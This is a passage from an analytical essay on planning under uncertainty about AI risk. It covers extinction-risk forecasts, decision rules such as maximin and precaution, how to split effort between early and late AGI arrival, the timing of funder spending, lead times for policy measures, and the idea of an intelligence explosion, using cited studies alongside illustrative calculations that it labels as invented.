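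The tail also has to be very fat. Nordhaus studied falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Severe falls were common, but the largest were rare enough that γ would have to be about 4 or more to cause the problem. Economists normally find lower values. This is weak evidence about AI, because the rest of the world could still trade with the countries that collapsed and send them aid.

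Nordhaus's best point is that the theorem contains no policies. If nothing can stop the worst asteroids, the harm they would do should not affect any decision. He therefore suggests moving the probability cutoff and checking how much the decision changes, rather than how much the expected loss changes. Suppose a building code covers only earthquakes with at least a 1 per cent chance a year, and keeps houses 100 metres from a fault. The much rarer earthquakes can be ignored if including them leaves the distance at about 100 metres, but no cutoff is safe if the distance keeps growing to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres as the cutoff is lowered.

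An invented example shows both patterns. Suppose each step towards a worse disaster is half as likely as the one before and 1.5 times as harmful, with the first step adding 1 to the expected loss. Counting 10 steps gives a total of 3.8 and counting 20 gives 4.0, so stopping at 10 leaves out little. If each step is instead three times as harmful, the totals are 113 and about 6,650. The second case supports Weitzman's warning that a limit on the worst case replaces infinity with an arbitrary number. *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011) tested fat tails in a climate model and found that estimates of welfare depended strongly on them. An AI planner should therefore test how much an estimate depends on the tail rather than assume that it depends little.

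### Estimates of extinction risk

All of this assumes some probability, and estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction differ enormously. The most careful comparison comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to Hadshar. The table gives their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

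| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The organisers paid participants for persuasive arguments, but few people changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm their existing beliefs because nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

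The groups also differed in ways unrelated to forecasting skill. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Question wording can matter even more. When researchers asked members of the public for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages, the estimates fell about a millionfold. An employee of the institute expects a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, but how much smaller is unknown.

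Short-term results have not settled who is right. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups did equally well on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, and both underestimated AI progress. Those underestimates are a reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress, but they are little evidence of how dangerous fast progress would be.

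Other estimates vary at least as much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people looked for the sources of their disagreement about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent for extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of about 50 per cent on a similar question from a self-selected audience at Harvard. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates as high as 99.9 per cent, many of them given without a deadline and based on different definitions of doom.

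*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a newer Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, asks narrower questions, including how likely AI is to directly cause the deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity. Many of the questions specify how fast respondents should assume AI progresses, which helps to separate disagreement about speed from disagreement about danger.

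### Are the numbers fit for policy?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments should not use such estimates at all. An insurer can justify a probability with records of similar events, and an astronomer can combine records with physics. Human extinction from AI has no similar precedent, and no reliable theory exists for calculating its probability. The estimate therefore depends on the forecaster's own judgement, which others could trust only if the forecaster had a good record on comparable questions.

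They argue that no track record could be good enough to show that a forecaster's tiny probabilities are reliable. One forecaster might always know the true probability, while another gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1 per cent. If they answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, it takes about 100 million forecasts under a common scoring rule to show reliably that the first is better. A forecaster who greatly exaggerates rare dangers could therefore still have an excellent record.

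This overstates the difficulty of testing forecasters. If both forecasters answer the same questions, the number of questions needed falls to roughly 100,000, and if every question is about an event with a true probability below 1 per cent, about 1,000 are enough. Researchers could run such a test, but Narayanan and Kapoor would still be right that skill at forecasting rare storms or bankruptcies might not carry over to forecasting extinction.

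They also argue that, to act legitimately, a government that restricts people's freedom must give them reasons they can examine, and that an expert's hunch is not such a reason. They would therefore reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

One reader, Aryeh Englander, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make it worse, and that a good policy should also help if the risk is high. This is a strong reply to their policy advice, though not to their criticism of probability estimates. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who worked at Metaculus, defends probabilities even for unique events, arguing that they let others check who has been right about AI progress and can supplement scenarios.

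A second reader pointed out that judging a policy requires an estimate of its effect, which a single probability of doom does not provide. Analysts can ask what an asteroid will do if nobody intervenes, but there is no such baseline for AI because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. A planner should therefore ask forecasters for the probability of doom both with and without the policy.

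### Deciding without trusted probabilities

Some decision rules don't require a single probability for each outcome. Maximin, for example, selects the option with the best worst case, which is equivalent to minimizing the maximum loss. Suppose a new AI system brings a gain of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 50 if it fails, while an older one brings a gain of 5 or a loss of 49. Maximin selects the older system because its worst case is better by 1, even though its good case is worse by 95, and it does so however unlikely failure is.

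Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. In Daniel Ellsberg's experiment, people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. Suppose a government has a reliable estimate of 1 per cent for the risk of a pandemic, while its estimates for an equally harmful AI disaster range from 0.2 to 1.8 per cent and average 1 per cent. A planner who uses a figure halfway between the average and the worst estimate would treat the AI risk as 1.4 per cent, and would pay 40 per cent more to remove it than to remove the pandemic risk.

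Ambiguity aversion can also count against precaution. If a safety measure is untested, an ambiguity-averse planner may prefer a familiar one that achieves less on average. Weitzman doubts that open-ended catastrophes need a separate rule, since in his model uncertainty about how likely extreme outcomes are already makes people more cautious.

Under the broad form of the precautionary principle, people should act against a serious threat before there is proof. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits the principle to cases that meet four conditions: nobody has reliable probabilities, people care little about what they could gain by taking the risk, the risky option could end in an unacceptable outcome, and that outcome is realistic. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein likewise favours precaution against catastrophes in particular, while taking the downsides of precaution into account.

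Suppose a developer could delay a model for three months to check whether it helps amateurs make a pathogen. If biologists can describe how the model would help them and little would be lost by waiting, Gardiner's conditions support the delay, even if nobody can agree on a probability. They do not support a permanent ban on medical AI, because patients would care a great deal about the treatments they lost.

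Sunstein is also known for the standard objection to the broad principle, that it can forbid every option. For example, releasing a powerful biological model might help someone start a pandemic, but withholding it might leave doctors without a vaccine for the next one. Weitzman asked whether his own version would "freeze all progress" if people took it literally, and admitted he did not have a full answer.

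The best answer is to judge the dangers of acting and of not acting by the same standard, and look for an option that avoids the realistic catastrophes on both sides. Here, the developer could give vaccine researchers supervised access while testing continues. If every option risks a realistic catastrophe, the planner cannot use the principle to choose between them and has to go back to comparing rough probabilities. This makes the principle much less powerful, but it no longer forbids every option.

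### Ranges, flip points and caps

A planner who distrusts the estimates can work backwards from the decision. Suppose the United States is considering a $5 billion programme against a catastrophe that would kill its whole population of 340 million. At $10 million a life, the loss is $3,400 trillion. The programme is worthwhile if the probability of the catastrophe is above

cost / (loss × share of the risk removed)

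The table shows where the decision changes under different assumptions about how well the programme works, and compares these points with the tournament medians of 0.38 and 3 per cent.

| Share of the risk removed | Decision flips at | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.0015% | Fund | Fund |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.15% | Fund | Fund |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% | Don't fund | Fund |
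| 1 in 100,000 | 15% | Don't fund | Don't fund |

The two groups' dispute matters in only one row, so evidence about whether the programme works may be more useful than another survey about doom. The figures overstate the programme's benefit, because the forecasts run to 2100 and many of today's Americans will have died of other causes by then. Halving the loss doubles every flip point but changes none of the entries.

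Reports to ministers should give the range of estimates as well as the middle. "Between 0.38 and 3 per cent" is better than the average of 1.7, but it still leaves out the experts' upper quartile of 12 per cent and the superforecasters who put the risk near zero. The report should also state the exact event, the deadline, who answered and whether they were asked for odds or percentages.

A funder can also cap the share of its budget that it spends on the basis of any one speculative estimate. Suppose a funder has $100 million, and one estimate implies that a project does 1,000 times as much good per dollar as any other. To maximise expected value, the funder would give that project everything. With a cap of 10 per cent, the project gets $10 million, and a higher estimate would not increase that amount. The funder gives up a great deal of good if the estimate is right, but avoids losing the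 whole budget if it is wrong.

No theory shows that the cap should be 10 per cent rather than 5 or 20, so the funder should set it before seeing the proposals. Projects that rely on the same guess should share one cap, or applicants could get around it by splitting a proposal. The cap should not apply to projects that are worthwhile on firmer evidence, such as pandemic monitoring that past outbreaks justify.

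## Dividing effort between early and late arrival

The basic rule for dividing effort is to weight each possible arrival date by its probability times the leverage of effort if that date is right. Leverage is how much one more unit of effort would change the outcome in that case.

Suppose, for illustration, that early arrival has a 30 per cent chance, and that an extra year of work would achieve three times as much in the early case as in the late case. Multiplying each case's probability by what the work would achieve gives 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for early arrival and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for late arrival. The next year of work should therefore go to the early case, even though late arrival is more than twice as likely.

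The rule covers only the next year of work. As more effort goes into one case, further effort on it has less leverage, and eventually the other case becomes the better use of time. To divide a whole budget, a planner also has to know how fast leverage falls and which work can wait.

### Why early arrival may offer more leverage

Ryan Greenblatt thinks most people who work on AI risk should focus on early arrival. If AGI comes soon, few people will have worked on its dangers, so each of them makes a larger difference. Today's companies, techniques and political leaders will probably still be the ones that matter, which makes it easier to choose useful work. Greenblatt also expects early arrival to be more dangerous, so there is more risk to reduce. If AGI comes late, other people have years to notice what work is missing and do it.

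Funding for the field is already growing quickly. The *ai safety funder bulletin* reports that the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, gave $400 million in 2025 and expected to give $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy expected to increase its giving from $60 million to $350 million. Work that matters only in the 2040s will probably have plenty of funding by then.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, put this reasoning into a model that compares AI within 20 years with AI 20 to 70 years away. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, Cotton-Barratt argues, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total effort. Each doubling of effort then adds the same amount to the chance of success, and the value of one more unit is proportional to 1 divided by the total. The value of early-case work relative to late-case work is

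(ratio of probabilities) × (ratio of relevance) × (late-case total effort / early-case total effort)

Relevance reflects how much more clearly people can see what a near problem requires. The median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work on the early case was about three times as valuable as work on the late case, even though the early period was less than a quarter as likely.

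A second model gives the opposite answer. It assumes that work attracts more work, so a 1 per cent boost to a growing field is still a 1 per cent boost when the deadline comes. The value of extra work then depends on the ratio of work already done on each case. The median estimate of that ratio was 3, so early-case work is worth 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as much as late-case work, which makes late-case work about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and leaned weakly towards more early-case work.

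The estimates were far apart. In the first model, the lowest answers to all three questions give a ratio of 0.12, and the highest give 153. The models show that an unlikely early date can deserve most of the effort, but they don't establish whether it does.

### Two ways to affect the long run

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, argues that this comparison omits how good the future would be if catastrophe were prevented. Preventing a catastrophe is worth more if the future afterwards is better, and how good that future is may depend on when AI arrives. The note compares three dates for the full automation of AI research, a different milestone from AGI: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

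Let *q* be the chance that humanity avoids an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control, and *V* the value of the future if it does. The expected value of the future is *qV*, and there are two ways to raise it:

- Takeover impact is the increase in *q* multiplied by *V*.
- Trajectory impact is the increase in *V* multiplied by *q*. Preventing a coup carried out with the help of AI is an example.

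To compare *V* across the three dates, MacAskill and Taylor both estimated the chance of clearing each of four hurdles, assuming no takeover and success at the hurdles above it. Taylor's estimate comes first in each cell.

| Hurdle | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controls nearly all resources | 76% / 80% | 80% / 87% | 75% / 80% |
| No other catastrophe, such as war or a pandemic | 97% / 99% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 96% |
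| Enough people with good values hold power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 20% | 55% / 14% |
| Society reflects well and different groups reach fair bargains | 50% / 35% | 55% / 42% | 40% / 40% |
| All four | 21% / 4% | 27% / 7% | 16% / 4% |

(The note gives Taylor's last figure as 14 per cent, but the four estimates multiply to 16 per cent.) Both authors rate 2035 highest. If AI arrives very early, it may improve so fast that a few people can seize power before anyone reacts. If it arrives late, China is more likely to lead, and both authors think extreme concentration of power is more likely under a Chinese lead than an American one.

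By these figures, the future is worth roughly 30 to 50 per cent more with arrival in 2035 than in 2027. For the early date to offer more leverage, someone who could cut the takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would have to cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start today probably meet that standard. They doubt that funders do, because large sums are hard to spend well in a year or two, and advise them to aim closer to 2035.

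They tentatively favour 2045 for trajectory impact. A takeover is less likely if society has had longer to prepare, so an improvement to the future is more likely to matter. They are unsure whether such improvements would be easier or harder to achieve by then.

The numbers are weak, and the paper acknowledges that the same exercise on another day could have put the early date first. But the structure of the argument does not depend on the numbers, and anyone who claims that early arrival offers more leverage should say which kind of impact they mean.

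### How the level of danger changes the answer

People who agree on when AGI is likely to arrive can still disagree about where effort would help most, because they disagree about how dangerous it is. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney describes two opposing arguments. If AI will probably turn out fine, most of the remaining danger lies in unusually early arrival, so effort should go to preparing for that. If AI will probably end in catastrophe, humanity survives mostly in futures where AGI comes late, so effort should go to those.

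If the chance of success rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve, extra preparation achieves most when the outcome is evenly balanced and little when failure or success is almost certain. On the standard version of the curve, the leverage of extra work, meaning how much it raises the chance of success, is proportional to *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the current chance. In an invented example, an optimist puts *q* at 50 per cent for early arrival and 98 per cent for late arrival. This gives values of 0.25 and about 0.02, so early-case work has nearly 13 times the leverage. A pessimist who puts *q* at 5 per cent for early arrival and 50 per cent for late arrival gets about 0.05 and 0.25, so late-case work has about five times the leverage.

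Delaney finds the arguments for focusing on early arrival slightly stronger and suggests planning around the date by which you think there is roughly a 30 per cent chance of arrival, the 30th percentile of your timeline. The three invented forecasts used earlier averaged a 28 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2029 and 60 per cent by the end of 2039. If the chance is spread evenly within the 2030s, the 30th percentile falls in 2030 and the median in late 2036. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic, since in theory a planner should weigh every date, but people who plan around the median can use it as a quick check.

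### Two dates, one budget

Another invented example shows how much depends on whether work can wait. There is a 30 per cent chance that AGI arrives in five years, and otherwise it arrives in 15. The budget is the same every year, and the benefit in each case rises with the logarithm of the work done for it. The planner chooses *x*, the share of the first five years' budget that goes to the early case.

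Suppose first that late-case work is just as useful if it starts later. The early case gets 5*x* years' worth of budget. The late case gets the remaining 5(1 − *x*), plus all of the following ten years, for a total of 15 − 5*x*. The planner maximises

0.3 ln(5*x*) + 0.7 ln(15 − 5*x*)

At the best split, moving a little money from one case to the other makes no difference, so 0.3/*x* = 0.7/(3 − *x*). This gives *x* = 0.9, or 90 per cent.

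A shortcut gives the same answer. With logarithmic returns, each case should get a share of the total work equal to its probability. For early arrival, that is 30 per cent of 15 years, or 4.5 years of work. All of it has to be done in the first five years, so it should take up 0.3 × 15/5 = 90 per cent of the work in those years.

Now suppose that late-case work pays off only if it begins in the first five years. Later money can keep a project going but cannot replace one that nobody started. The late case then depends on 5(1 − *x*) alone, and the planner maximises

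0.3 ln(5*x*) + 0.7 ln(5(1 − *x*))

The best point is where 0.3/*x* = 0.7/(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 0.3, or 30 per cent.

Most real work falls in between. If a dollar spent on the late case after year five is worth *d* times a dollar spent on it now, and the chance of early arrival is *p*, the best share for the early case is *p*(1 + 2*d*), capped at 100 per cent.

| Chance of early arrival | Late work can't wait (*d* = 0) | Waiting halves its value (*d* = 0.5) | Late work can wait (*d* = 1) |
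|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 30% | 30% | 60% | 90% |

Someone who gives early arrival a 10 per cent chance and thinks work on the late case can wait should put the same share of their effort into the early case as someone who gives it a 30 per cent chance and thinks the late-case work can't wait. Whether that work can wait therefore matters as much as the probability of early arrival, although people argue far more about the probability.

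Waiting can also be better. In an essay older than Cotton-Barratt's paper, Ord suggested that specific research done decades ahead could have less than a tenth of the value it would have if done later, because it might address the wrong risk or be much easier with better tools. In the example, once money for the late case is worth about 17 per cent more if spent after year five than if spent now, the whole early budget should go to the early case. A later budget 17 per cent larger would have the same effect.

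Wrongly assuming that late-case work can wait does more damage than wrongly assuming it can't. If the work can wait, spending only 30 per cent of the budget on the early case is equivalent to wasting about 14 per cent of the budget. If the work can't wait, spending 90 per cent on the early case is equivalent to wasting about 64 per cent. A planner who thinks it equally likely that the work can or can't wait should therefore spend about 41 per cent on the early case, much closer to 30 than to 90. Getting the probability slightly wrong matters far less. When the work can wait, using a probability of 25 per cent instead of 30 is equivalent to wasting less than 1 per cent of the budget.

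### Does work for one case help in the other?

The example has so far assumed that each piece of work helps in only one case. Greenblatt believes that work aimed at early arrival generally stays useful if AGI comes late, whereas work aimed at late arrival helps less if AGI comes early. In the version of the example where late-case work can't wait, the best share of effort for the early case doubles from 30 to 60 per cent if half of all early-case work also counts towards the late case. If instead a fifth of late-case work counts towards the early case and nothing transfers the other way, the best share falls from 30 to 12.5 per cent.

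Greenblatt is probably right about people and organisations. A team that spends two years testing current models will still exist if AGI takes another ten years, and its members will know more. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a rapid expansion prompted partly by shorter timelines, and its author thinks most of the work would be worthwhile even if timelines turn out to be long.

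Research results may not last as well. *Broad Timelines*, Ord's Forethought essay on planning with a wide range of dates, points out that there were no large language models nine years earlier. A safety technique that relies on how current models work could be useless for whatever replaces them, and a law that names today's companies could become outdated in the same way.

The reverse transfer may also be better than Greenblatt expects. Nesov argues in *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that even a hopelessly incomplete research programme could help if AGI comes early, because people could hand it to AI systems to continue. This requires AI systems that can do the research in the time remaining and that people can trust with it. It also favours recording ideas clearly over finishing them. The argument doesn't extend to projects such as a half-built treaty organisation,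 which people can't hand over in this way.

### What a government or a funder should do

A government can start by separating the late-case plans that can wait from those that can't. Suppose half the value of its late-case work comes from slow projects, such as building a specialist agency, and half from work that later staff could do equally well. With a 30 per cent chance of early arrival in the two-date example, the early case should get about 46 per cent of the first five years' budget and the slow projects 54 per cent. The work that can wait should get nothing until year six. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Ord similarly advised governments to hedge against early AI while also building institutions and treaties that may take many years.

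How to divide effort also depends on the country. Delaney thinks American policy matters whenever AGI arrives, while the policies of China and of middle powers matter more if it arrives later. On that view, a British or Canadian minister should give somewhat more weight to the late case than an American official with the same forecast, at least for work meant to influence how AI is developed. This reasoning doesn't apply to protecting hospitals and power grids at home, because early arrival would threaten them in any country.

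Funders have to decide how fast to spend as well as which arrival date to prepare for. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder that spends money on research and on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. If safety is moderately difficult, the best spending rate in the model up to 2030 is about 30 per cent of the funder's capital a year for a median AGI date of 2030, 12 per cent for 2040 and 10 per cent for 2050. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders at the time spent at most 3 per cent, so the model favoured faster spending even with a late median, though it relies on their guesses about returns.

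Aiming at 2035, as MacAskill and Taylor advise, is therefore consistent with spending quickly now, because organisations need years to hire, train and earn trust. *we need unhobbled donors* adds that new donors may not be ready to give before the critical period, so for existing donors, giving too early is a much smaller mistake than giving too late.

Funding can still grow faster than the staff needed to allocate it. *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that as timelines shortened, Coefficient Giving put more effort into filling gaps for which it had received no good applications. Staff have to work out what is missing and find people to do it, which takes far more time per dollar than judging applications. A funder worried about early arrival may do more good by hiring grantmakers than by raising its budget.

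Funders who are unsure when AI will arrive should not spend long refining their forecasts, but those who are nearly certain should look hard for evidence that they are wrong. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, extended the model to a funder unsure whether the median arrival date was 2027 or 2039. Moving from 40 to 60 per cent confidence in the earlier date hardly changed the value of the best plan. Correcting a funder who was nearly certain of the wrong date raised the funder's estimated success by 20 to 40 per cent, depending on which date the funder had believed.

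### Training or immediate work

*Timelines to what?* applies the same reasoning to a person who could start an entry-level policy job in January 2027 or first take a two-year master's degree. The degree would make each later year of work 40 per cent more effective until the end of 2036, after which it would make no difference. The two options tie if the median date is the end of 2033, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the effect.

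The essay replaces the median with "decision importance", the share of important decisions about AI that people will make in each period. Some of these decisions come after AGI. Greenblatt's forecasts imply about a 25 per cent chance that AI research is fully automated by September 2028 and 50 per cent by March 2031, but Greenblatt places 40 per cent of decision importance after 2036. The essay then multiplies each share by a guess about leverage and rescales the results so they add up to 100 per cent.

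| Period | Decision importance | Leverage | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The student gives up everything before 2029 in return for a 40 per cent gain from 2029 to 2036. Without the leverage figures, the student loses 15 points and gains 0.4 × 45 = 18, so the degree is slightly better. With them, the student loses 44 and gains about 17, so immediate work is much better.

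The weak point is the assumption that leverage is three times as high before 2029 as it is later. It comes from a 2024 internal survey that asked a somewhat different question, and according to the essay it may be totally wrong. But leverage before 2029 only has to be more than 1.2 times the later level (18/15) for immediate work to be the better choice. If it is three times the later level, the degree would have to double the student's later effectiveness to break even.

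The example also assumes that a beginner is as effective in 2027 as in 2035. If a new employee would achieve only a third as much in the first two years, the loss falls back to 15 points before rescaling, and the degree is again the better choice. For someone choosing between a degree and a job, finding out what the job would involve is probably more useful than reading another forecast.

This is why Delaney recommends that people specialise even if they agree on the probabilities. Someone already working at a leading AI company or in a key government post can affect what happens next year and should concentrate on preparing for very early arrival. A secondary-school pupil can do little about next year but may be influential in 2040. A movement shouldn't give everyone the same career advice, because if all its members prepared only for next year, they would have no successors.

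Long projects also lose less value than people tend to assume. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a book that takes about five years to have an effect keeps about 80 per cent of its value. Ord had once thought AGI was too close to justify writing another book. Direct work may still be better because it is more neglected now than it will be later. If a person's best option would take five to ten years to have an effect, Ord guesses that it remains the best about half the time, since the best option is often several times better than the next.

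### When the expected date passes

Preparing only for the most likely period is no safer than preparing only for the median date. Ord takes one of Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts of when AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and divides it by American presidential term. The next term is the most likely, at 35 per cent, which leaves a 65 per cent chance that such AI arrives in some other term.

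Staking everything on an early date can exhaust the people who do the work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team's work is useful whenever AGI arrives, and that the team works 30 per cent harder for five years but then loses half its normal capacity to burnout. It will have done 6.5 years' worth of work instead of five if AGI arrives in five years, but 11.5 instead of 15 if AGI takes 15 years. If returns to the work are logarithmic, the extra effort is worthwhile only if the chance of early arrival is above about 50 per cent. A team in this position that gives early arrival a 30 per cent chance should therefore keep to a pace it can sustain.

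Campaigners can use up their credibility in the same way. Ord expects some people to dismiss concerns about AI when 2027 passes, because many news reports presented the scenario *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. Campaigners can reduce the damage by always giving a range, though "it could be next year or in 25 years" makes a weaker headline.

Fear of embarrassment can also keep people from preparing enough for early arrival. Cotton-Barratt notes that a justified 1 per cent chance will usually look like zero in hindsight, and that it is hard to ask people to spend years on work that will probably seem wasted. Employers should therefore record the probability and the reasons for the work at the start, and judge staff by how well they prepared rather than by whether AGI arrived early.

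Work that takes many years to mature is easy to neglect because it rarely looks like the best option over the next three years. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Giving What We Can, which Ord and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage donations to effective charities, has more than 10,000 members. These examples were chosen because they succeeded, and many fields and movements never grow. But a planner who funded only projects that produced results within three years would have missed them.

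Ord suspects that the world at large does too little about early arrival and that specialists in AI risk do too little about late arrival. *Timelines to what?* questions whether the specialists' current division of effort is far wrong. Nobody has measured that division properly, and Delaney suggests analysing how much effort now goes to each timeline. One of Delaney's readers proposes a table with types of work as rows and arrival dates as columns, in which planners rate the leverage of each combination as high, medium or low. Comparing this table with the analysis of current effort would show where leverage is high and hardly anyone is working.

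## Choosing what to do now, what to prepare and what to leave

A planner who has split a budget between early and late arrival still has to decide which projects to start this year. Some measures take so long that they have to begin before anyone can be sure they are needed. Others can wait for better evidence with almost no harm. Many fall in between, and for these the planner can often do the slow, cheap stages now and postpone the expensive ones.

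### Four questions about each measure

A planner can sort a list of measures by asking four questions about each one:

1. How long is the lead time, including the time to pass laws, hire people and test the result?
2. How short might the warning time be, counting from the day the people in charge accept the signal?
3. How hard would it be to reverse the measure, and how hard would it be to reverse the harm if nobody took it?
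4. What would the measure cost if AI progress turned out to be slow?

The first step is to compare a measure's lead time with the likely warning time, because if the lead time is longer, work has to start before the warning. Suppose a network of laboratories that detects new pathogens takes three years to build, and officials expect one year's warning of an AI-designed virus. If they wait for the warning, the network will open two years after the virus appears. To be ready in time, they have to start at least two years before the warning, when they have no recognised signal to justify the expense.

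They may not have to build everything at once. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the whole network costs 100 and that facing the virus without it costs 1,000. Design, permits and training take the first two years and cost only 15, and construction takes the third year and costs 85. Officials who finish the early stages now and build when the warning comes will be ready if it really lasts a year, which they think happens three times in four. If *p* is the chance of the virus, and there is time to finish the early stages, the expected costs are:

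| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Build the network now | 100 |
| Finish the early stages and build on warning | 15 + 335*p* |
| Wait | 1,000*p* |

Preparing has the lowest expected loss if *p* is between about 2 and 25 per cent. If the warning lasts a full year only half the time, the range narrows to between about 4 and 15 per cent, so a planner who chooses to prepare should check how reliable the warning is.

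Planners tend to overestimate warning time because they forget how long it takes to notice a signal and agree on what it means. In the earlier income-support example, ministers lost five months this way. Warning time also shrinks when progress speeds up. If officials' signal is a time horizon one tenth as long as the dangerous one, they would have had about 23 months to respond at the old pace, when the time horizon doubled every seven months, but have only about 12 at the recent pace of 3.6 months.

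The planner uses the other two questions to decide what to do about measures that can't wait. If a measure is cheap and easy to reverse, the planner should start it. If it is expensive or hard to reverse, the planner should look for stages that can be completed now to bring the remaining lead time below the warning time. The entries in this table are invented, and another government might fill it in differently.

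| Measure | Lead time | Warning time | Easy to reverse? | Cost if progress is slow | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A team that tests new AI models | 2 years | None | Yes | Low | Do now |
| Income support for displaced workers | 2 years | 6 months | Partly | High | Prepare: pass the law, build the payment system |
| Licences for AI developers | 3 years | 1 year | No | High | Prepare: draft the law, train inspectors |
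| Retraining for one occupation | 6 months | 1 year | Yes | Moderate | Leave |

Some expensive measures have no cheap early stage. For these, the planner has to compare expected losses instead, and may reasonably decide not to adopt the measure.

### A century of research in ten years

If AI takes over research, many warnings could arrive at about the same time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI would then probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

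They begin with the supply of research labour. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. On the trends of early 2025, the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let developers run 25 times as many equally capable AI researchers each year as the year before. This makes hardly any difference while AI does little of the world's research, but once AI contributes as much as people do, total effort would begin to grow at close to the AI rate.

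Making progress ten times as fast takes far more than ten times the research effort, because researchers use up the easy ideas first and duplicate more of one another's work as their numbers grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade, or nearly double every year. In their conservative case, in which training runs stop growing and AI does not speed up its own improvement, effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. In their model, that is enough for more than 300 years of progress.

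The model covers only thinking, but much research also needs laboratories, materials and time. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required increase to 10,000-fold, though the allowance is a guess. Their conservative case still exceeds that figure a thousand times over. They also point out that a century's worth of progress on average does not require progress in every field. Mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance quickly while drug trials and particle physics advance slowly. Such progress would be very different from the last century's, which included penicillin and the contraceptive pill as well as the computer. A planner who accepts the argument should therefore prepare first for decisions about software, surveillance and cyberattack, where research needs few physical experiments.

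The acceleration also depends on AI matching human researchers, and adding more AI systems that cannot do original research would not achieve that. In the first tests by Kapoor and colleagues, expert reviewers firmly rejected papers written by leading AI agents. Because those tests measure today's systems, they are better evidence about when the acceleration might start than about how fast it would go.

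MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate what the acceleration would feel like by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The first atomic bomb falls three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to choose a reply to Khrushchev. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

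Decisions pile up if technology speeds up and government does not. Suppose a government faces five major decisions about new technology in a normal decade and spends three years on each, so that on average it has 1.5 under way. If technology moves ten times as fast and the government does not, it has 15. To keep the number at 1.5, it would have to make each decision in a tenth of the time, and people cannot read, argue and change their minds ten times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the effect to technology advancing at its usual pace while everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

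### What later AI can and cannot solve

A sceptic might answer that the same AI would help with the decisions, so people only need to work out in advance how to make superintelligence trustworthy and can leave the other problems to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. If AI is about to transform the search for new drugs, for example, paying people to look for candidates by hand today achieves little. They would also leave most work on nanotechnology until later, apart from training a few experts.

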